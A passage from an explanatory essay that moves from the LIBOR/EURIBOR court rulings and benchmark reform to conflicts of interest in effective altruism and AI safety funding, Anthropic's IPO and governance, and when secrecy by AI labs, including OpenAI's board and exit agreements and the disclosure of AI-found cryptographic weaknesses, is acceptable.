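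In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed both men's convictions. The judges reasoned that a bank's estimate is a statement of opinion, which is false only if the person giving it does not hold that opinion. What the person believed is a question of fact for a jury. A trader's wish for profit may explain why a submitter lied, but it does not prove that the submitter lied. The judges could not see why a submission of 2.53% should count as false if it was the submitter's best estimate and the submitter kept to it after considering what would help the bank.

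The British judges also rejected the American test. A bank can always borrow if it offers to pay more than the market rate, so under that test an inflated estimate could never be false. Even Hayes's lawyers did not argue that the test was correct in English law.

The traders won their appeals for different reasons. The New York judges found that the prosecutors' evidence could not prove fraud. The London judges found "ample evidence" on which a jury could have convicted, but held that the trial judges had instructed the juries wrongly. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the Serious Fraud Office decided a retrial would not be in the public interest. No jury will therefore decide whether Hayes and Palombo were guilty under the correct instructions.

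### What the courts did not overturn

The Supreme Court cleared Palombo without accepting his view of the rules. His lawyers argued that EURIBOR's code of conduct let a bank consider its own interests when choosing among equally reasonable rates. Several people who had helped create EURIBOR agreed. Nikolaus Bömcke, the code's main author, said a bank could pick whichever of two equally appropriate rates suited it without making a false statement.

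The judges still held that the code forbade submitters from choosing a figure for profit, even within a reasonable range. They compared a submitter to a teacher who thinks an essay deserves between 75 and 80 marks, and gives it 80 because the parents have promised money for a high mark. Nobody would excuse this, even if the teacher honestly believed that 80 was reasonable. The judges added that people would stop trusting a benchmark once they learned that banks were choosing the figures for profit.

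This argument applies beyond banking. If a grantmaker considers several applicants equally good and picks a friend, the choice may be defensible, but outsiders cannot tell how much the friendship counted. The more room a decision leaves for judgement, the more reason outsiders have to worry about the decision-maker's interests, because it is harder for them to show that the result is wrong.

But breaking the EURIBOR code was a breach of contract by Barclays, not in itself a crime by Palombo. The prosecution never claimed that he had read the code. The trial judge wrongly gave the jury the impression that any submitter who considered the bank's interests was breaking the criminal law.

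Market custom did not excuse the traders either. The judge at Hayes's trial told the jury to assess honesty by the standards of ordinary reasonable people, not those of bankers, "even if many or even all regarded it as acceptable". Hayes's lawyers did not dispute this instruction in the Supreme Court. The jury could consider market norms only in deciding whether Hayes had realised that ordinary people would think him dishonest.

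The two judgments left the fines, the regulators' findings and the guilty pleas in place. Five other traders' convictions may now be unsafe, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal proceedings/matters concluded* (2025). In 2012, Parliament created a specific offence of knowingly or recklessly making a false or misleading statement while setting a benchmark. Prosecutors must still show that the statement was false or misleading, so a submitter's real opinion could matter in future cases too.

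### Are bankers less honest at work?

One possible explanation for the LIBOR scandal is a dishonest culture in banking. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal tested this idea on 128 employees of a large international bank. They first asked a randomly chosen group about their jobs, to make them think of themselves as bankers, and asked the others about unrelated matters, such as how much television they watched.

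Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results. Participants knew in advance which side would win, and each winning toss was worth $20. To make the task competitive, the researchers paid people only if they reported winning at least as much as a randomly chosen participant in an earlier trial. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but an honest group should report wins on about half of its tosses.

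The bankers who were asked about television and similar topics reported winning 51.6% of tosses, close enough to half to be luck. Those who were asked about their jobs reported winning 58.2%. If nobody hid a win, the second group lied about roughly 16% of its losing tosses. Employees in other industries did not cheat more after similar questions about their own jobs, so the effect seemed specific to banking.

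The gap between the two groups was less than one toss in ten, and all of the bankers worked for the same bank. In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019), Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the test with bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. Reminding them of their profession did not make them significantly less honest. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal replied that the banks willing to take part might not be typical. That is possible, but the bank in their own study had also agreed to take part, so it might not be typical either.

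The experiments suggest that some banks may have a culture that encourages cheating, but not that banking makes people dishonest everywhere. LIBOR also had problems that did not depend on culture. Outsiders could hardly check the estimates it relied on, and the employees who made them had colleagues who could profit from the result and sometimes could profit themselves.

### Replacing estimates with transactions

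Financial authorities eventually replaced LIBOR with rates calculated from actual loans. For dollars, the main replacement is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has published since 2018. It is the median rate, weighted by the size of each loan, on overnight loans backed by US government bonds. For sterling, the Bank of England publishes SONIA, an average rate on unsecured overnight loans.

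A trader can no longer move the benchmark by asking a colleague to submit a different number. Shifting SOFR would require making real loans at unusual rates, which costs money, and the market is so large that even a big loan has little effect. Manipulation is still possible, though. Barclays' traders had sometimes encouraged colleagues to make real deals at rates that might influence other banks' EURIBOR estimates.

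The new rates also have drawbacks. With LIBOR, a company knew at the start of a three-month loan how much interest it would owe, but with a rate based on overnight loans, it may not know until near the end. Lenders can use a forward-looking version of SOFR, but this is derived from the prices of futures contracts rather than from actual three-month loans. LIBOR also tended to rise when banks had trouble borrowing, which helped protect lenders whose own costs were rising. SOFR provides less of this protection because it is based on loans backed by government bonds.

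All versions of LIBOR ended in 2024 (LexisNexis' *UKSC*, 2025), but EURIBOR continues. Its administrator changed the method in 2019 to make banks use real transactions where they could, and judgement only where there were too few transactions.

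## How have regulators and critics judged the community's overlapping money, jobs and friendships?

In AI safety, the person recommending a grant may live with people who work for the organisation receiving it, much as LIBOR submitters worked alongside the traders who profited from their estimates. The main official judgment on ties of this kind came in 2024, when the Charity Commission for England and Wales criticised an effective altruist charity's procedures but found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. Critics, including some effective altruists, think the ties also affect which research gets money and which opinions people dare to express. The sums involved have been far larger since November 2026, when Anthropic's stock market debut made many of its staff rich.

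### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) gives this influence as the main reason for the grant. The funder thought a few organisations outside universities and government might build extremely powerful AI, and it wanted to be close to one of them. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates.

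At the end of the same page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Amodei and Christiano's two roles, as advisers to Open Philanthropy and employees of OpenAI, may matter more than the house. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind largely because of its technical advisers' views, but it did not say whether it had asked these two. If it had, two OpenAI employees helped a funder conclude that OpenAI was worth funding. Their advice could still have been sound, since OpenAI did become one of the most important companies in AI. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal, so the grant does not look like a favour that friends had requested.

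Open Philanthropy also presented the existing relationships as an advantage, because they would help the two organisations communicate. It described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". An outsider could see the same facts as a reason for someone else to make the decision.

That August, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures and removed most of the old ones from its website. It kept a few because people had already discussed them publicly or because readers needed them to understand a grant. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that the organisation had changed its mind about what information was important to share, and that some disclosures seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees for no good purpose. Staff who investigate grants must still report relevant relationships internally, and the people who approve grants consider them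 before deciding.

The privacy argument has some force, since a grantmaker's partner may never have agreed to appear on a funder's website. But under the new policy, only people who work for the funder hear about a friendship and decide whether it matters. Disclosure may not make outsiders trust a grant, but without it they cannot tell which grants to ask about.

The people in the 2017 disclosure became more closely connected afterwards. Daniela Amodei married Karnofsky, and the Amodeis left OpenAI to found Anthropic with five others. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who set up Open Philanthropy with his wife, Cari Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic. Staff have also moved from the funder to the company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was leaving after almost seven years to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's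 AI model. He had led the team that examined the funder's main beliefs about AI risk. He was open about the move, and nothing suggests that it broke a rule.

### FTX and the Charity Commission

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the best-known example of "earning to give", or making a lot of money in order to donate it. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, a hostile account of the effective altruism movement, Torres (2026) traces Bankman-Fried's connection with it to a 2012 lunch with William MacAskill, who became his moral adviser. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

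Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity that ran several of the movement's main projects, held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and related bodies when the exchange failed. One of its trustees was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to the foundation's Future Fund, which made grants for work on the long-term future. The charity reported this to the Charity Commission as a serious incident on 19 November. It had excluded the two trustees from discussions and decisions about the bankruptcy by 2 December. The Commission opened a formal inquiry on 19 December.

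The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (22 May 2024) concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the charity's money. They set the FTX funds aside and asked the National Crime Agency for a "defence against money laundering", which protects people who report that money they hold may come from crime. After independent legal advice, the charity agreed to return $4,246,503.16. The Commission took no part in that settlement.

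The charity's procedures before the collapse were much weaker. Its governing document explained how to manage conflicts of interest, but trustees and staff had received no formal training or guidance on recognising or reporting them. New trustees did not have to declare possible conflicts until October 2022, a month before FTX failed. It could be unclear whether the two trustees with FTX roles were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. The charity had also failed to follow its financial policies or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

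The Commission said these gaps had exposed the charity to risk. It found no evidence that conflicts over the FTX Foundation's money had gone unmanaged, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. Both trustees with FTX ties resigned during the inquiry. The Commission gave the charity formal advice in January 2024.

Having trustees on both sides of a donation looked bad, and the charity's lack of a process for handling such conflicts was a failure of governance. Neither proves that a trustee favoured FTX, since trustees can act sensibly even when procedures are poor. Bankman-Fried's fraud caused the harm to FTX's customers, and the inquiry did not link the charity's lax paperwork to that fraud.

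Effective Ventures (2024) announced that the inquiry had found "no wrongdoing". The Commission did not use those words, though they are a defensible summary of its findings on the trustees. The charity's statement quoted the praise and mentioned its new safeguards against conflicts, but left out the missing disclosure rule, the neglected financial policies and the safeguarding incident that the inquiry had also examined. Like the official descriptions that Hilgartner studied, the statement was accurate but incomplete, and a reader who then turned to the Commission's report could feel misled.

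The inquiry covered one British charity, so it could not settle whether the movement should have been more suspicious of its biggest new donor. The economist Tyler Cowen observed that almost nobody connected with the Future Fund had foreseen the danger to the fund, and asked why anyone should trust the same people to predict human extinction. Professional investors in FTX also missed the fraud, which makes the failure less peculiar to effective altruists, although those investors had not claimed to specialise in foreseeing disasters.

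Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, complained in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) that effective altruism's link with Bankman-Fried was getting more scrutiny than its influence on AI research. She argued that the movement was driving a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. The Commission did not examine this kind of accusation, and even perfect conflict-of-interest forms would not address it, because Gebru objects to what the money pays for.

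### Sexual misconduct

In February 2023, Time magazine reported that several women had accused men in effective altruism of sexual harassment, coercion or assault. The accounts raised a problem that grant disclosures do not cover. If a person's colleagues, housemates and potential funders all belong to the same circle, refusing someone's advances or complaining about them may put a job or a grant at risk.

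On 12 February Effective Ventures sent the Commission a second serious incident report, about an incident that involved a former trustee and happened before that person joined the board. The Commission named nobody and did not connect the incident with Time's article. The person resigned, and the trustees looked for similar problems elsewhere in the charity. They found none, but concluded that the charity needed clearer ways of handling complaints. They rewrote its safeguarding policies, the rules for protecting people from abuse, and the Commission advised them to strengthen the new version further.

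These findings cover a single organisation, so they cannot show how common misconduct was across the movement. After Time's report, some members called for reform, while others pointed out that nobody had shown effective altruism to be worse than other communities of young professionals. They could not settle this without a survey, but complainants need a safe way to report abuse even if it is no more common than elsewhere. The Centre for Effective Altruism, then part of Effective Ventures, already had a team that took complaints, though someone who feared the movement's leaders might have hesitated to go to a team those leaders employed.

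### Criticism from inside

In January 2023 about ten effective altruists published an anonymous critique of more than 20,000 words on the movement's forum. Most of them worked on extinction risk and similar dangers, and they had written most of it before FTX collapsed. They accepted the movement's aims but thought its members were too alike, deferred too much to leaders, and depended on too few sources of money.

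Community members say "value-aligned" means sharing the goal of doing the most good, but the critics thought it meant accepting a whole set of views, including longtermism and a particular way of estimating risks. If the critics are right, a grantmaker who looks for value-aligned applicants may turn away experts who share the goal but doubt those views. The critics said they had seen grantmakers dismiss scientific work for this reason.

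They also said that members welcomed technical corrections, such as a proposal to rate a charity 12% higher, but resisted criticism of powerful people or basic assumptions. Their best example was an entry in a contest that offered prizes for criticism of effective altruism. The entry warned about conflicts of interest and the danger of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires, including Bankman-Fried. Its author used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career, and the entry won no prize. Forum users voted down a related comment that gave reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, and its writer eventually deleted it.

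The critics also said that several senior figures tried to stop the researchers Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp from publishing a paper criticising the movement's approach to extinction risk, mainly for fear of offending funders. If so, people who depended on the funders' money acted on a guess about what the funders would dislike, and the funders did not need to threaten anyone.

Prominent funders had already said they valued a range of opinions and that applicants should feel free to disagree with them. The critics believed the funders were sincere but doubted that this was enough, because they saw few grants going to strong critics and found that the grantmakers had similar backgrounds and beliefs. Strong critics could also receive few grants if they rarely applied or if their proposals were weak.

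Wealthy donors can also reply that the money is theirs and that nobody is entitled to a share of it for disagreeing with them. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims a right to a grant, but it does not help a donor find out whether a plan is mistaken, because the people best placed to say so may need the donor's next grant.

The critique's evidence was limited. It relied partly on personal experience that readers could not check, and its writers did not all agree with every point. Their anonymity made their stories harder to test, but it also fits their claim that open criticism was risky. They published on the movement's main forum, so the community was not closed to criticism of this kind, at least when it was anonymous.

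### Anthropic's new wealth

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic's shares began trading at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Each owns about 240 million shares. At $83 a share, a founder who keeps the promise would give away about $16 billion and have about $4 billion left.

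Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees have also promised to donate shares. The company matches staff donations with its own stock and has set aside 5% of its shares for a charitable fund. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the fund might be worth $80 billion, the staff pledges $23 billion and the company's matching gifts $53 billion. Donors have handed over little of this so far, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) points out that other investors bear part of the cost of the company's donations.

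Some of the pledges began in job interviews. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, reports that an interviewer asked one applicant, now a former employee, whether he would give two-thirds of his shares to charity. He said yes, but was unsure whether the job depended on it. An employer may reasonably look for people who care about more than money, but an applicant who feels pressed to make a promise does not make it entirely freely. The question also favors people who already think like effective altruists.

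Thousands of people will decide where the donations go, and some of them have no connection with effective altruism. Many nonprofits hope for a share, including some that fight extreme poverty and others that study the welfare of wild animals. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. But even if the new money reaches charities through hundreds of donors, it will all have come from the same company. The share price fell 13% on the second day of trading, which cut the value of the founders' pledged shares by about $17 billion. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014.

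*Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that the movement's money mostly supports its own members. Coefficient Giving granted roughly $840 million in 2025, of which nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, chiefly AI, and about $150 million to global health and development. The article also criticises Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, for hiring Caroline Ellison, who ran FTX's sister trading firm and was convicted of fraud. Hiring someone with a conviction breaks no rule, but many people objected, and the appointment gave critics an easy example of the community favouring its own members.

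The grant totals are weaker evidence. They show that Coefficient Giving spends more on AI than on poverty, but not that it picks AI researchers because they are friends or that their work is poor. Jacobin also says that AI safety can hardly be short of money when Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion. But that valuation reflects what investors expect the company to earn, and is a poor guide to how much anyone spends on reducing the danger. The movement also still pays for bed nets. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion.

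### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders can give away most of their shares without losing control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes five classes of common stock. Public investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders but no right to profits.

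Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors through its own special share. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the four current trustees. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is a former managing director of GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded. The other three are Ben Bernanke, who once led the US Federal Reserve, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat is empty.

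In principle the trust is an independent check, because its members would not profit if the directors put sales before safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety closely, doubts that the trust can restrain the founders. He concluded from the filing that founders and employees together could overrule it. He also thinks the trustees look better suited to general corporate governance than to AI safety. The founders keep their special share until fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

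Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two agreements attached to Anthropic's IPO filing that permanently give Dario Amodei, the chief executive, the votes on donated shares held by two charities. The charities can benefit from the stock but cannot use it to vote against management.

None of this is secret or, on its face, improper. Anthropic told investors that Class A shareholders would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. Special shares for founders are common, and 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders who fear that investors would push for recklessness have a reason to keep control. But outsiders must then rely on seven people, two of them siblings, and on a trust that their company designed.

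Public remarks by Anthropic's founders have not made their ties to effective altruism easier to judge. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) draws on a New York Times investigation that dates Dario Amodei's involvement with the movement to 2008. In 2023 he said he was sympathetic to much of effective altruism but did not consider himself an effective altruist. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in 2025 that she was no expert on it and did not identify with the term, but her 2017 wedding website had described her and Karnofsky as "both excited about effective altruism".

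People leave movements, and a wedding website is poor evidence of what someone believes eight years later. FTX, and later the Trump administration's attacks on the movement, also gave the founders reason to keep their distance, as Forlini reports. Still, the family and financial ties exist whatever the founders call themselves. If a company plays them down, an ordinary biographical fact may look like a discovery when a journalist reports it.

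### Is the movement too close to the industry?

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists have become too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. Williams would rather see humanists lead. The article appeared the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

There is plenty of evidence that the community's money, jobs and friendships overlap. If governments banned the most advanced AI, or companies paused development for years, Anthropic's shares would probably fall, and its founders and staff would have less to give away. A nonprofit that expects some of this money therefore has a financial reason to prefer milder policies, even if nobody at Anthropic ever mentions the subject. This is a conflict of interest, but showing that it changed a nonprofit's recommendations would require evidence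 such as a group softening its position after receiving a donation. Whether effective altruists are too willing to hand the future to AI is a question about their beliefs, which can't be answered by examining their finances.

Moskovitz and Tuna have tried to address their own version of this conflict. In 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so they would not personally profit from it. The transfer removes the suspicion that they fund AI safety to enrich themselves. But the nonprofit still gains when Anthropic's shares rise, and according to Pollard, they have not disclosed which nonprofit it is, so outsiders cannot tell which organization has that interest.

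Members usually defend these ties by saying that experts in a small field are bound to know one another. Open Philanthropy's disclosure policy says that ruling out grants to people its staff know would mean losing some of its best opportunities. This was plausible in 2017, when the funder could name only two organisations that met its criteria for a close partnership, and anyone qualified to judge them was likely to have friends at one or the other. Personal ties can also improve a decision, since a former colleague may know that an impressive applicant doesn't finish projects.

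The defence that the field is small has weakened as the field has grown, and people sometimes use it to justify too much. A small field explains why a grantmaker knows an applicant, but it doesn't justify the grantmaker taking part in the decision.

British charity law is stricter about appearances than Open Philanthropy's policy. In its advice to other charities, the Charity Commission told trustees to avoid situations in which their personal interests "may be seen to conflict" with their duties, and to manage any conflicts that arise. It warned that conflicts are more likely when a board is small or its members are closely related. Within three weeks of FTX's bankruptcy, Effective Ventures had excluded both trustees with FTX ties from decisions about the company, and the remaining trustees were able to run the charity's response.

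## When do outsiders accept secrecy from AI safety researchers and companies?

Open Philanthropy stopped publishing most of the ties between its staff and grantees, partly to protect people's privacy. AI safety researchers and companies also withhold research findings, and OpenAI has hidden its reasons for dismissing a chief executive and the terms on which its staff left. Outsiders have been most willing to accept secrecy when they could see how publication would endanger them, and when someone other than the people keeping the secret had examined the hidden material. They have been much less willing when secrecy mainly protected the people who imposed it.

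### Why withhold true information?

The standard safety argument for keeping information hazards secret comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which distinguishes several ways true information can be dangerous. Some hazards lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. Others lie in a general idea. For example, a rival who learns that a nuclear bomb is possible knows that an effort to build one can succeed. Even published facts can be hazardous, because an attacker has countless options to search through and public debate about the most damaging ones shortens the search.

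Secrecy can also backfire, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom illustrates the allure of secrets with *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Bostrom catalogues information hazards without weighing them against the benefits of openness. His catalogue includes harms to businesses, such as embarrassment or a rival firm learning a company's methods, which he calls an "intellectual property hazard". A company could therefore correctly describe almost anything it would rather not publish as an information hazard.

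### Private by default

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Scientists normally expect to publish unless there is a reason not to.

MIRI worked on basic concepts, such as what it means for a machine to pursue a goal. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), written mainly by its director, Nate Soares, uses two comparisons to explain why publishing this work could be dangerous. Interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors, makes calculations more reliable but not faster, so a discovery like it would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it helped researchers invent the systems that can. A discovery like that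 might help others build powerful AI before anyone could control it. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make, so it favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

Some of MIRI's other reasons for secrecy had little to do with danger. Researchers reported that they thought more freely in closed retreats. They also saved time by not explaining half-formed ideas or justifying their intuitions to a wide audience. These are sensible reasons for a small team, but secrecy would offer the same benefits to anyone who dislikes criticism.

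MIRI said openly that it expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. It would get less feedback and have more trouble recruiting, and donors would struggle to judge whether its work deserved their money. In December 2020 it announced that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Outsiders could not see what MIRI had tried, so they could not tell whether the approach was hopeless or whether a critic might have found the problem sooner. Still, MIRI depended on voluntary donations, so a donor who disliked the secrecy could stop giving.

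A large company whose products affect everyone is harder to avoid. When such a company withholds the details of a model, it may fear misuse, imitation or a lawsuit, and outsiders can't tell which. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size and training method. Both reasons may have been sincere, but readers could not tell whether OpenAI would have published the details without competitors.

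### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The directors said he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to its investors. Two of the four who voted for the dismissal, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and many people therefore guessed that they had acted out of fear of the technology. Rumours of a dangerous breakthrough followed. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive, denied that a specific disagreement about safety was the cause, but did not say what the cause was.

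More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. They complained that the board had never given them written evidence, despite their repeated requests for facts. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed even though he had voted to dismiss Altman. Many of the staff also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Within five days OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

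Toner gave a fuller explanation on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors had kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop it.

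That plausibly explains the secrecy before the vote, but not the silence afterwards. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, gave another reason in 2025: the directors felt unable to reveal that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had supplied some of their most detailed evidence. Protecting a source is reasonable, but the board could have asked an outside lawyer to examine the evidence before the vote and report on it without naming anyone.

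An outside law firm, WilmerHale, reviewed the dispute only after the board had lost. It read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require dismissal. The summary attributed the board's decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

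OpenAI did not publish the full review, and the new board that commissioned it had replaced the directors criticised in the review, so outsiders had to trust the new directors about the old ones' failings. Toner's account and the summary can both be true, because a board may lose trust in someone who misinforms it about safety without objecting to any particular product.

The review identified no rule that OpenAI's board had broken. The board lost because it asked people whose jobs and savings depended on the company to accept an accusation they could not check. They might have sided with Altman even if they had seen the evidence, but the board's silence made it easy for them to side with him.

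### OpenAI's exit agreements

Six months later, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and safety, refused anyway, expecting to give up about 85% of his family's wealth.

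Many companies use non-disparagement clauses, usually in return for severance pay. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that it had put them in some severance agreements, and said it was removing them. OpenAI's terms were harsher because they threatened pay that people had already earned. They also left the public unable to tell whether a former safety researcher was silent because they had no complaints or because they had agreed not to criticize the company.

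Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. His signature made his explanation harder to accept, though it does not prove that he had read every provision. OpenAI removed the clause from its exit papers and released former employees from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Nobody is known to have lost equity, so any harm came from warnings that people did not give, and that harm cannot be measured.

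In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's staff agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to waive their right to whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. An SEC rule bars companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations, and the agency has enforced it against private companies too. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports. The terms looked bad whatever the SEC decided, but the complaint does not establish that OpenAI broke the rule.

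Even a successful complaint would have solved only part of the problem. The SEC's rule covers securities violations, and many other whistleblower laws protect only people who report a breach of the law, so an employee who reported a grave but legal risk at an AI company could go unprotected.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees of frontier AI companies who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, and the company may not use a contract to stop them. The danger must involve a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Large companies must also offer an anonymous internal channel. But the law does not cover an engineer whose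 job doesn't involve safety risks, or protect someone who goes to a journalist instead.

Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. In the US, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in 2025 to protect AI workers who blow the whistle, including those who report dangers that break no law.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

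Anthropic has published some discoveries that could help attackers. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in operation. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running its code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES attack was harder to check because it only made an existing kind of attack faster. A computer-checked proof helps with such results, but experts must still check that it proves the right statement.

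In November Anthropic had a more sensitive result. Its models had found a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new "post-quantum" standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic showed the work privately to several cryptographers and published it on 30 November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of respected specialists, found that the attack would take more computation than known attacks, so it was no practical threat. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, praises this process and argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, but notes that announcing the panel had fed rumours of a catastrophe.

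A separate discovery became public in a much less orderly way. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to post-quantum standards immediately, because AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, saying that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and did not say when they would publish more. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards.

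Some people outside the companies could vouch for the discovery. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and valid. His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying that his firm had been briefed but could not yet give all the details. Security researcher Christopher Soghoian understands that the experts who know more have promised to keep quiet.

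This is better than having only the companies' word. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it might gain from a weakness that other countries do not understand. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the agency already knew about the flaws. Only people with access to classified information could answer. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. He also wants it to speak through NIST, the civilian body that sets encryption standards, instead of the NSA.

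The secrecy was also incomplete. The NSA had told organisations which algorithms to look for in their systems. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, noticed that the list included most elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet, but exempted two of the stronger ones, and he inferred that someone had found a way to weaken the others. He later added that a reliable source had told him a common curve called P-256 was "broken", a word cryptographers use even when an algorithm is only weaker than expected. Foreign spies can read the same list. If Schneier is right, the companies are still protecting their method but have lost control of what Bostrom would call the idea.

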